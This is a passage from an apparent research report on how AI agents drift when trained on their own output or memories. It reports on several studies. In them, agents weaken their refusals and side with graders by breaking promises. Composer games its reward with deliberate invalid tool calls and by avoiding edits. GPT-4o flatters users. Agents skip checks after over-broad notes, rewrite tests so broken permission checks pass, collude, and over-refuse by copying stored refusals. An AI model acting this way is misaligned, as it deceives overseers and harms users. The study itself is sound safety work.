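Another protection is to keep the original data. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that adding each round's generated text to the earlier data, instead of replacing that data, can prevent collapse. Wang and colleagues tested this method on GPT-2, along with one that kept 10% of the original articles in every round. Both methods prevented collapse and lowered the right-leaning share in the tenth generation to about 42%, below its level before the first synthetic round.

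But keeping original data in the training mix preserves only the qualities that data has. When Wang and colleagues started with only centrist articles and kept 10% of them in every round, the text stayed readable, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, because the kept articles pushed the model further toward centrism. A developer who wants to preserve a balance of views needs original data with that balance.

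### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pass on a trait through its outputs even after every output that shows the trait has been deleted. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke simple formatting rules, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before, though the data contained only numbers. The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not share a starting model.

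A simple linear model shows why a shared start matters. Suppose a model's output on an input $x$ is $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ are its weights. The teacher and the student both start from $\theta_0$, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to $\theta_0+\delta$. If the student then takes one small step, of size $\eta$, towards matching the teacher's output on $x$, its weights change by $\eta(\delta\cdot x)\,x$. The part of this change that lies in the teacher's direction is proportional to

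$$\delta\cdot\big[\eta(\delta\cdot x)\,x\big]=\eta(\delta\cdot x)^2\ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, whatever $x$ is about. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers therefore also tends to move the student towards the weights that gave the teacher its preference for owls. If the student had started from different weights, matching the same outputs could have moved it in any direction relative to $\delta$.

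Subliminal learning is most likely when the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it share a starting point, as they nearly always do in self-training. Filtering the outputs can remove flattering sentences or reckless advice, and an outside check can confirm that every remaining answer is right. Neither would necessarily remove the trait, because the remaining text still carries traces of the weights that produced it.

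Using a different model as the student may not fully solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found that models passed on their political and other value preferences through training data with no explicit opinion questions, and their students included models from other families. Such data may contain visible hints that numbers do not, so the mechanism could differ.

A trait can pass from one model to the next without growing, and the evidence on growth still applies to traits that spread this way. But this kind of spread affects how a developer should respond to an unwanted trait in a self-trained model. If she restarts from the original weights and retrains on the old data with the offending passages deleted, the trait may come back. Having a model without the trait regenerate the data is safer.

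## Agents whose weights are updated from their own runs: laboratory tests and production evidence

The models in the previous section mostly answered single questions, but an agent learns from whole runs. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, traits grew reliably when some outputs were preferred over others and the weights were carried forward. An agent's training often meets both conditions. A few research groups have measured how an agent's other habits change as its skill improves, and two companies have described faults that reached their users.

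### Refusals before and after self-training

Absolute-Zero is a method for training a language model without outside data. The model writes coding tasks and then solves them, and a Python interpreter runs the code to check each answer. Shao and colleagues gave the same harmful requests to four models trained this way and to the models from which training had started. The requests used no tricks to get past refusals.

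The first three columns show the share of answers that an automatic judge rated safe, on sets of 400, 300 and about 21,000 requests. The last column shows the share of 160 requests to write malware that the coding models refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
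| Qwen2.5-14B-Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. Chance could explain one drop of a few points on 300 or 400 requests, but it would not lower every score. Meanwhile, the models became more skilled, and the 7B coding model's MATH-500 score rose from 54.0% to 72.6%.

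To see when the loss occurred, Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The safe rate fell gradually over the whole run. No single event caused the decline, unlike the case of the refund agent in the introduction, whose behaviour changed after one high rating.

They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer from its own attempts while a separate program sets it harder and harder tasks. After self-training, it completed something unsafe in 55.3% of 140 risky tasks, up from 39.5% before. One task was to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers on social media. SEAgent refused before self-training but edited the video as asked afterwards.

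Part of SEAgent's rise in unsafe completions may come from greater skill, because an agent that can't finish a task can't finish a harmful one. Its average success rate on ordinary tasks in five applications rose from about 11% to 35%. But GPT-4o also judged whether the agent intended to do the unsafe thing, and that measure rose in most categories too. The results for single categories are weak evidence. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. No group of fewer than 72 tasks could produce both CAPTCHA percentages, so the number of scored tasks must have changed between the two tests.

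### Whether self-training caused the loss

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals no matter who wrote the data. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 for models that already had safety training. In 2024 Qi and others argued that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Refusals usually open with a phrase like "I can't help with that". If a model trains on thousands of answers that go straight to the solution, it becomes less likely to open with a refusal, even to a harmful request.

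This explanation fits Absolute-Zero well. Shao and colleagues inspected the tasks and solutions that one model had written for itself and found ordinary, harmless coding problems. Refusing such a problem earns no reward, so training makes refusals rarer on coding tasks, and the change can carry over to requests for malware. That would also explain why the largest drop was on RedCode-Gen, where the harmful requests are coding tasks.

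To separate the effects of self-training from those of fine-tuning in general, researchers would need to train the same starting model for as long, on as many coding solutions, but with solutions written by people or by a different model. Shao and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their closest experiment kept the self-made data but changed the training method. They collected every problem that the 7B coding model had solved correctly during its training and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on those solutions. The copy's safe rate on HarmBench was 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning and 70.5% for the starting model.

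They conclude that optimisation pressure may be a main cause. Ordinary fine-tuning on the results did more damage than the loop of setting and solving tasks, so the loop isn't needed for the loss to occur. The experiment can't show how much the source of the data matters, because both versions learned from the same model's work. The two methods may also have changed the weights by very different amounts.

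The choice of starting models also makes the result harder to interpret. Two of the four were base models, which have had little training to refuse anything, and all four gave unsafe answers to roughly a third of the HarmBench requests before the training. A base model's answers may also count as safe only because they are too muddled to be useful, and training that makes them more coherent would then lower its safe rate. This is less of a problem for RedCode-Gen, whose scoring separates clear refusals from code that doesn't work. The decline in safety doesn't seem limited to models with weak safety training, since AgentGen, a planning agent built on the chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also became less safe after training on generated tasks.

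The experiments support the claim that these training procedures weakened refusals, but not that a model's own data weaken refusals more than data from another source. Weaker refusals matter to a developer either way. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a chosen dataset can add examples of refusals, but a loop in which the model writes its own coding tasks will not produce any unless the developer builds them in.

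The interpreter's checks were correct, but they did nothing to protect refusals. The models may have lost the habit of refusing, which their training never exercised, without acquiring a harmful aim.

### How much the repair restored

Shao and colleagues tried to restore the 7B base model's refusals by using DPO, a preference-training method, on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe responses from an existing dataset. The safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%, and they describe the repair as only partly effective.

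On a test of 400 requests, the model gave 18 fewer safe answers after self-training, and the repair restored 13. The remaining gap of five is small and could easily depend on which requests the test contained, so the result gives little reason to think that the loss was permanent.

It also doesn't show whether the fault had become entrenched. Testing that would require giving the same 1,000 pairs to the original model. If they raised its score from 64% to 75%, for example, self-training would have made the model much harder to improve. If they raised it only to 66%, the self-trained model would have responded at least as well as the original. The repair also relied on outside data and human supervision, which Absolute-Zero was designed to avoid.

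### Agents that repeat the same reasoning

Self-training can also degrade the skill a developer is trying to teach. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on four tasks: choosing between slot machines, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and shopping on a simulated website. In each training step, a model made 16 attempts from each of eight starting positions, and the environment supplied the reward.

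On the slot machines and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Early in the slot-machine runs, the models considered various meanings of the machines' names and guessed what each machine might pay. Later they repeated the same phrases almost every time. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a line of reasoning that happened to earn a reward, and that reasoning crowds out the alternatives, much as the greedy agent in the theory section stopped trying rewrites. On the shopping task, the models improved without collapsing, probably because they were already fairly good at it.

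In one frozen-lake run, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same position dropped sharply at step 40, while performance was still close to its best. The average reward collapsed at step 90, at about the time the gradient, which determines the size of each change to the weights, began to spike. In Sokoban, the spread and the average fell together near step 10, so there was no early warning.

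Wang, Wang and colleagues treat the gradient spikes as the point at which collapse becomes irreversible. This describes runs that continued with the same settings, but a developer who had saved the weights from before the collapse could restore them.

Their main remedy was to train on the starting positions where the agent's rewards varied most. The model learns nothing from a position where all 16 rewards are equal, and the comparison is most informative when eight attempts succeed and eight fail. In the frozen-lake runs with PPO, a method that trains a second network to predict rewards, keeping the 75% of positions with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140. Keeping only 50% prevented it for the length of the run. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no such network.

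This filter does nearly the opposite of the confidence thresholds for image classifiers, which kept the examples the model was surest about. An agent with an outside check can learn most from uncertain cases, but a classifier without true labels has to avoid them because it can't tell which of its guesses are right.

A follow-up found a form of the problem that one of these warning signs can miss. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, divide the variety in an agent's reasoning into two parts:

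$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the situation and $Z$ is the reasoning. $H(Z\mid X)$, which developers often monitor, is the entropy of the reasoning within one situation. $I(X;Z)$, the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation. Suppose two agents face four equally common kinds of puzzle, and each has four stock paragraphs. The first agent picks a paragraph at random, so its entropy within each kind of puzzle is 1.39 and its mutual information is zero. The second always uses the one paragraph that fits, so its entropy is zero and its mutual information is 1.39. A developer who monitored only entropy would think the first agent was healthier.

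Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate the mutual information by calculating which of the current prompts the model would most likely have written a piece of reasoning for. With 64 prompts, this picks the right one 1.6% of the time if the reasoning is unrelated to the prompt. In their runs, the estimate fell before performance did, while entropy stayed high. It was a better warning than entropy, but still a rough one. Across runs, its rank correlation with final performance was 0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

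Their explanation involves two common additions to the training objective, the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. Both affect the model's weights about equally on every prompt. When all the attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, the task reward has no effect on the weights, so only these two terms change them, pushing the model toward text that is varied but unrelated to the puzzle. To test this, they sorted the prompts by how much the rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter. Performance and mutual information were highest for the quarter with the most varied rewards and fell steadily as the variation decreased.

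Training mainly on prompts with varied rewards raised the peak success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on the frozen lake. It made almost no difference on two mathematics tasks where the model already succeeded more than 90% of the time. It also stopped helping when the lake became so slippery that chance largely determined the outcome, since varied rewards were then weak evidence about the agent's choices. The models in both papers' main experiments had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how often much larger agents develop the same problem.

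### What a model does when its grader and its developer disagree

An agent can also keep improving while the reason for its good behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Their main finding, mentioned in an earlier section, was that later versions sided more with the grader.

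They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. According to the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy should break more promises than the second if the model follows its grader, and fewer if it follows OpenAI's leadership.

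| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check whether later versions simply believed the documents more firmly, Højmark and colleagues used 14 other coding tests in which the documents described harmless preferences, such as one style of quotation mark over another. The models' sensitivity to the grader's preferences tended to rise during training. Their sensitivity changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicting preferences of two other parties, with no grader involved, which counts against a general increase in belief.

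The refund example needed this kind of test. Telling the model about the grader in the prompt would have worked less well, because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test. Reading the models' reasoning would also have missed cases. In tests of two versions from the o3 line, 39% to 42% of runs ended in an action aimed at the grader, but the models mentioned the grader in their reasoning in only 30% to 32% of runs.

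The results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. They don't show how the released o3, which did have safety training, would behave. They also don't show whether approval is the tested model's final goal or a means to another goal. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to be hard to remove, because it can earn the same reward as the intended motive, but they didn't test how much further training that would take.

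### The sycophancy update of April 2025

The grader's preferences can also be the problem, for example when the graders are users who enjoy agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

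The model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it before its release liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. The user trial could hardly have exposed the fault, because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward and, as in co-training, a second check helps only if its errors differ from those of the first.

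OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours. This was a clear case of drift with little entrenchment, because the company noticed quickly and still had the old weights. It still mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

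OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings and how much from the other changes, which included updates to memory and newer data.

### A habit that reached the next model

Restoring old weights is not enough to remove a fault once a later model has learned from the faulty model's output. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, usually as part of a metaphor. By GPT-5.4, "Nerdy", a personality that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Nerdy answers therefore used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other answers.

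The cause was a reward for sounding playful and nerdy. OpenAI compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be Nerdy, but during training the words also became more common in answers without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate.

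The company had also used answers generated during reinforcement learning as fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

This is very close to the experiment Geodesic proposed with the same word, except that nobody planned it. It is also the clearest public case of a production model passing a habit to its successor through generated text. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) warns that the same fault in several related models doesn't prove that one passed it to another, because the fault may have a common cause. Finding the words in the training data shows that there was a route for the habit to pass from one model to the next. To measure how much that route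 contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain GPT-5.5 without those examples, and it reports no such experiment.

The habit also became harder to correct as it spread. Changing one reward might have been enough at the start, but OpenAI eventually retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also had to instruct the model's coding version not to talk about goblins.

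### Training on live use every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its agent Composer much more often. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026, according to the online course publisher Daily Dose of DS), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

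In trials against the earlier version, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and the agent's delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways the agent learned to exploit the reward.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any run with an invalid call, and Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail the task. Suppose a success scores 1 point, a failure scores −1 and a discarded run scores 0. An agent with a 20% chance of success would average −0.6 points by trying and 0 by making an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

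In the second, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the company noticed and changed the reward. In the introduction's example, an agent began deleting files without asking because shorter runs ranked higher. Composer instead drifted toward asking more, so the direction of drift depends on details of the reward that may seem minor when a developer writes it.

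Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when an agent doesn't help them. This is plausible for faults that annoy users but less so for faults they like, as the users who approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed. The company says it discovered even the problem with Composer's questions through its own monitoring, not through complaints.

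Frequent updates also let small changes add up quickly. An agent updated every five hours goes through about 33 updates in a week. A habit that becomes 1% more common with each update would be almost 40% more common by the end of that week, although consecutive versions would look much the same. Cursor hasn't published measurements of traits such as deference or caution over many versions, so we don't know whether anything like this has happened.

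### Which of these systems trained on their own output

Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts counts as self-training, but some of the systems in this section are harder to classify.

| System | Did it train on its own output? | Public evidence of change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero | Yes, including the tasks | Safety tests every 10 steps for two models |
| SEAgent | Yes, on tasks set by a separate program | One test before and one after |
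| AgentGen | Unclear, because other language models may have produced the data | One test before and one after |
| The *RAGEN* agents | Yes | Full training curves |
| o3 | Yes, during reinforcement learning | Saved versions from one run |
| GPT-4o update | Partly, because its training also used answers from people and other models | A description of one update, without scores for sycophancy |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Yes, and later models reused earlier output | Word counts across several models |
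| Composer | Yes, with rewards from users' reactions | Three trial results and a chart of how often it edits |

The evidence is weakest for the most widely used systems. OpenAI and Cursor described faults they had already found, and these descriptions give little indication of how many they missed. Neither company has published how much of its training data came from its own models, or compared training on that data with training on an equal amount from elsewhere. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the later Composer 2.5, lists the additional data used for its pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed. Outside researchers can measure how a released model behaves, but without this information they can't tell whether a habit came from the model's own earlier output, users' ratings or text that people wrote.

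## Agents that store and reuse their own experience without retraining

Training changed the weights of the agents in the previous section, but an agent with a memory can also learn from its own output while its weights stay fixed. After a task, it stores the whole run or a lesson drawn from it. For the next task, a search program picks the most relevant entries and adds them to the prompt. The model acts with those entries in view, and the agent then stores the new run in memory too.

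Each step has a counterpart in the loop that trains a classifier on pseudo-labels.

| Step | Classifier | Agent with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Produce | Labels an image | Attempts a task and draws a lesson |
| Filter | Keeps labels above a confidence threshold | Applies an admission rule, or stores everything |
| Update | Retrains on the kept labels | Adds retrieved entries to the prompt |
| Repeat | Labels the remaining images | Attempts the next task and stores the result |

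Unlike self-training, storing experience in a memory leaves the model's weights unchanged, so emptying the memory restores the original model exactly. People can also read, correct or delete an entry, which is much harder with a belief stored in weights. An entry affects only the tasks for which it is retrieved. But a single retrieved entry can determine what an agent does next, whereas one wrong pseudo-label among thousands barely changes a classifier.

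Errors carry over through memory as they do through labels. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a driving agent that stored its own planned routes with a version whose memory held the correct routes. The agent that stored its own routes did worse almost immediately.

### Refusals after harmless work

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and store strategies from its runs. They then gave it the 160 malware requests they had used on the self-trained models. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the memory and 54.4% with it. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the memory, the agent neither clearly refused nor wrote code that counted as a success. The agent also solved more problems with the memory, 60% of a set of 50 compared with 46%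 without it.

The comparison is flawed because the prompt with the memory was longer and included an instruction to use the stored strategies to help complete the task. Either difference might have weakened refusals, whatever the strategies contained.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the effect of length. They let seven models gather experience from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful ones. With memory fixed in advance, the models carried out more harmful requests in all 21 comparisons. For five models that kept adding to memory as they worked, the researchers also replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web requests each model carried out.

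| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length therefore explains little of the rise. The likely cause is the one suggested for Absolute-Zero in the previous section. Harmless tasks contain nothing to refuse, so the memory fills with examples of carrying out instructions. Retrieving more of these examples per step made the agents less safe, even though each example was harmless.

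Part of the rise in unsafe responses came from memory helping agents issue commands that worked, rather than making them more willing to do harm. Zhao and colleagues inspected the cases in which memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred because stored examples had corrected the format of the agent's output.

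In another test, the agent also stored experience from 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones. If it had carried out the harmful tasks, safety fell further. If it had refused some or all of them, the stored refusals largely prevented the decline in safety, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. An agent can copy a retrieved refusal into a task it should complete, just as it can copy an action.

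### Notes that outgrow their occasion

Most of those models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested several of Anthropic's 2026 models. In one experiment, the agent did a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, it received a task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, where a check would have revealed a problem.

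Without a memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the check in less than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. A raw transcript of the same chore had a smaller effect, with rates of 10% to 60% across the two models. Much of the harm therefore came from how the models wrote their notes. In one note, a model wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", without mentioning the chore. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said.

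A second experiment is closer to the report's central question, because every stored success was real. Agents repaired outdated tests for correct code, so updating the test was the right fix. After ten such sessions, they faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. In 82% of cases, Sonnet 5 with its own notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 3% without a memory and under 1% with raw transcripts.

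A perfect outside check would have passed all ten repairs. The error was in the lesson, which had lost the condition that made it true. A developer could correct it by adding a few words to the note. The same error would be harder to find in a model's weights.

Greater capability did not protect agents consistently. On coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, notes from the same kind of repair raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, rose only from 18% to 19%. But after users complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them, Fable 5's notes led it to report flaws in 54% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%. Liang and colleagues designed their high-stakes tasks to expose harm, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

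### One well-rated refund

Shao and colleagues observed the refund agent described in the introduction over 100 simulated conversations, in which language models played the customer, the service agent and the rater. They gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. In the logs, the well-rated refund appears between rounds 50 and 60.

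One event could have such a large effect because the agent's prompt listed the past success rate of each action. Suppose the agent has explained the shop's policy 20 times and satisfied 14 customers, a rate of 70%. A single well-rated refund would be listed at 100%, making refunds the action with the highest success rate. The coding agent in the theory section also drew a conclusion from too little evidence when it gave up on rewrites after one failure.

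The self-trained Absolute-Zero models lost their refusals gradually, whereas the agent with memory failed suddenly. This difference makes sense, since each training step changes the weights only a little, while a new memory entry enters the prompt in full. But the sudden failure comes from one simulation with ten queries per test, and the two experiments used different models and measured different faults. Memory also doesn't always change behaviour suddenly. In Zhao and colleagues' online tests, it made agents less safe within the first few dozen tasks, but no single event explained the decline, and the agents did not recover.

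It is also unclear what the ratings measured. The rating model's prompt in the paper's appendix is for a sales scenario and allows a high score only if the seller lies about the product.

A more controlled test covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, with three successes and three failures for each scenario. In the customer service memory, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and policy explanations 2% of the time. The prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. When a customer asked only what the exchange policy was, an agent issued a refund.

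Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe, compared with none without memory. In one of the three runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39 unsafe responses out of 40 and GPT-5 gave 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a customer with a bullet wound in the chest advice about deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the same customer to hospital and explained that safety had to override the satisfaction scores. These memories were extreme, so the test shows how models use a badly skewed record but doesn't measure how often an agent would build one.

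Telling the agents that their memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide for themselves cut the unsafe share from 71.8% to 51.4%. For the coding agent, similar wording raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% without lowering the number of bugs it fixed. Moving the memory may help less than rewording it. In *The Compliance Trap* (2026), misleading memories did about as much damage below the web page the agent was reading as they did in its system instructions.

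The partial success fits the earlier distinction between a mistaken belief and an aim. A warning not to trust the records can correct the belief, but it helps less when the agent has been prompted to seek high scores.

### When breaking a rule pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are rewarded for dropping a habit they learned in training. The title refers to a shift in which recent rewards come to outweigh earlier training. The agents' weights stay fixed, while the record of their past choices and rewards grows in the prompt.

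In the first test, an agent could solve a mathematics problem by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 points from its score, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A right answer earned 1.2 points on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of success by more than about 42 percentage points on a simple problem, or 10 percentage points on a hard one. The agents worked through simple problems, where skipping the tool was sensible, and then faced hard ones. Two versions of Qwen3-4B had extra training, by DPO or GRPO, to use the tool.

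| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start → round 5 | Accuracy on hard problems, start → round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The extra training helped at the start, but its benefit was gone by round 5. The word "tipping" fits these results poorly because tool use fell unevenly over several rounds, and its steepest fall came at different times in different models. Accuracy also moved up and down between rounds, so small differences at the end mean little. As with the repaired tests, the agents received correct feedback but generalized too broadly from it.

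The second test had a real tipping point, because collusion succeeded only if enough of the eight agents chose to join. Successful colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2, failed ones by 0.8, and agents that didn't collude kept theirs. Colluding therefore raised an agent's capital on average when the chance of success was above one half. Every agent saw what all the others had done and the results.

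Training with GRPO had lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7% when four colluders were needed. If eight agents each collude independently with that lower probability, at least four do so 31% of the time and at least six only 3% of the time. Everyone's estimate of the odds then rises after an early success and falls after an early failure. Consistent with this, Han and colleagues found that collusion spread when two or four agents were enough and nearly vanished when six or eight were needed. In one run with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

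They conclude that current alignment training gives limited protection, but one of their results is more encouraging. In a bargaining game with eight agents, a model trained by DPO to keep to its assigned side seldom abandoned it over six rounds, while violations by the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini increased. The colluding agents didn't need a false belief to collude, just as an agent that aims for high ratings doesn't need one to pursue them.

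### Errors that outlive the rule that caused them

Deleting a wrong rule from an agent's memory may not be enough, because of what Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. The rule shapes the runs in which the agent follows it, the agent stores those runs in memory, and it later draws new rules from them.

Suppose a coding agent stores the rule "when a test times out, raise the time limit". It follows the rule in 20 runs, and the tests pass. A developer notices the rule and deletes it. The 20 successful runs remain in memory, all with raised limits, so the agent may write the same rule again the next time it looks for patterns in its successes. To remove the error, the developer has to find every run that the rule influenced and every rule that came from those runs. This is possible if the system logs what each run retrieved. Restoring a copy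 of the memory from before the first bad rule is simpler, but it discards all the good lessons since then.

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence that stores runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each task, the agent either uses similar past runs directly or writes guidance from them and deletes it afterwards. They compared this design with three other memory designs over ten rounds of learning. The table shows success rates on new tasks for two of the three models and two of the three sets of tasks.

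| What the agent stores | Llama-4-Scout, household | Llama-4-Scout, science | Gemma-4-31B, household | Gemma-4-31B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.3% | 9.4% | 72.7% | 44.2% |
| Runs | 41.6% | 20.0% | 96.0% | 51.7% |
| Rules | 42.7% | 18.9% | 92.7% | 46.7% |
| Runs and rules | 33.3% | 7.2% | 95.3% | 56.3% |
| Runs, with temporary guidance | 54.7% | 30.6% | 97.3% | 54.1% |

With Llama-4-Scout, storing both runs and rules was worse than storing either alone, and on the science tasks it was worse than having no memory. Gemma-4-31B did better on the science tasks when it stored both, so the claim in the paper's title doesn't hold for every model. Anti-Persistence beat the other three memories in eight of the nine combinations of model and task.

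These scores don't prove that error reproduction was the cause. Anti-Persistence also learns which of four ways of using past runs works best on similar tasks, and that alone could raise success. The researchers found links between earlier and later rules, which they call consistent with error reproduction. Their design could still let the agent reproduce errors, because the temporary guidance affects runs that the agent keeps.

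### A memory that cleans itself or fills with one error

A memory from which nothing is ever deleted can still become more accurate, if new entries are right more often than old ones. Suppose it holds $n$ records, a share $f$ of them false, and the agent's next record is false with probability $g$. The expected change in the false share is

$$\frac{nf+g}{n+1}-f=\frac{g-f}{n+1}.$$

If 20% of an agent's stored records are false, the false share falls when 10% of the new records it writes are false and rises when 30% are. The outcome depends on how readily the model copies what it retrieves, and models copy a false answer more often when more of the retrieved records contain it.

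Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* by letting agents write to such a memory for 150 steps. Runs that began with 90% false records usually ended with almost all records true or almost all false. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended in a middle range that would have held 20.6% if outcomes had been evenly spread, so the average over all runs described very few of them. The first few steps usually determined the direction, and chance in what the agent retrieved during those steps could decide it.

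False records also took over with stronger models. Chen and colleagues had predicted that this would happen in fewer than half of the runs with frontier models, but it happened in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prior knowledge gave some protection. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the false answer 71% of the time for facts where their prior knowledge was weakest and 41% of the time where it was strongest.

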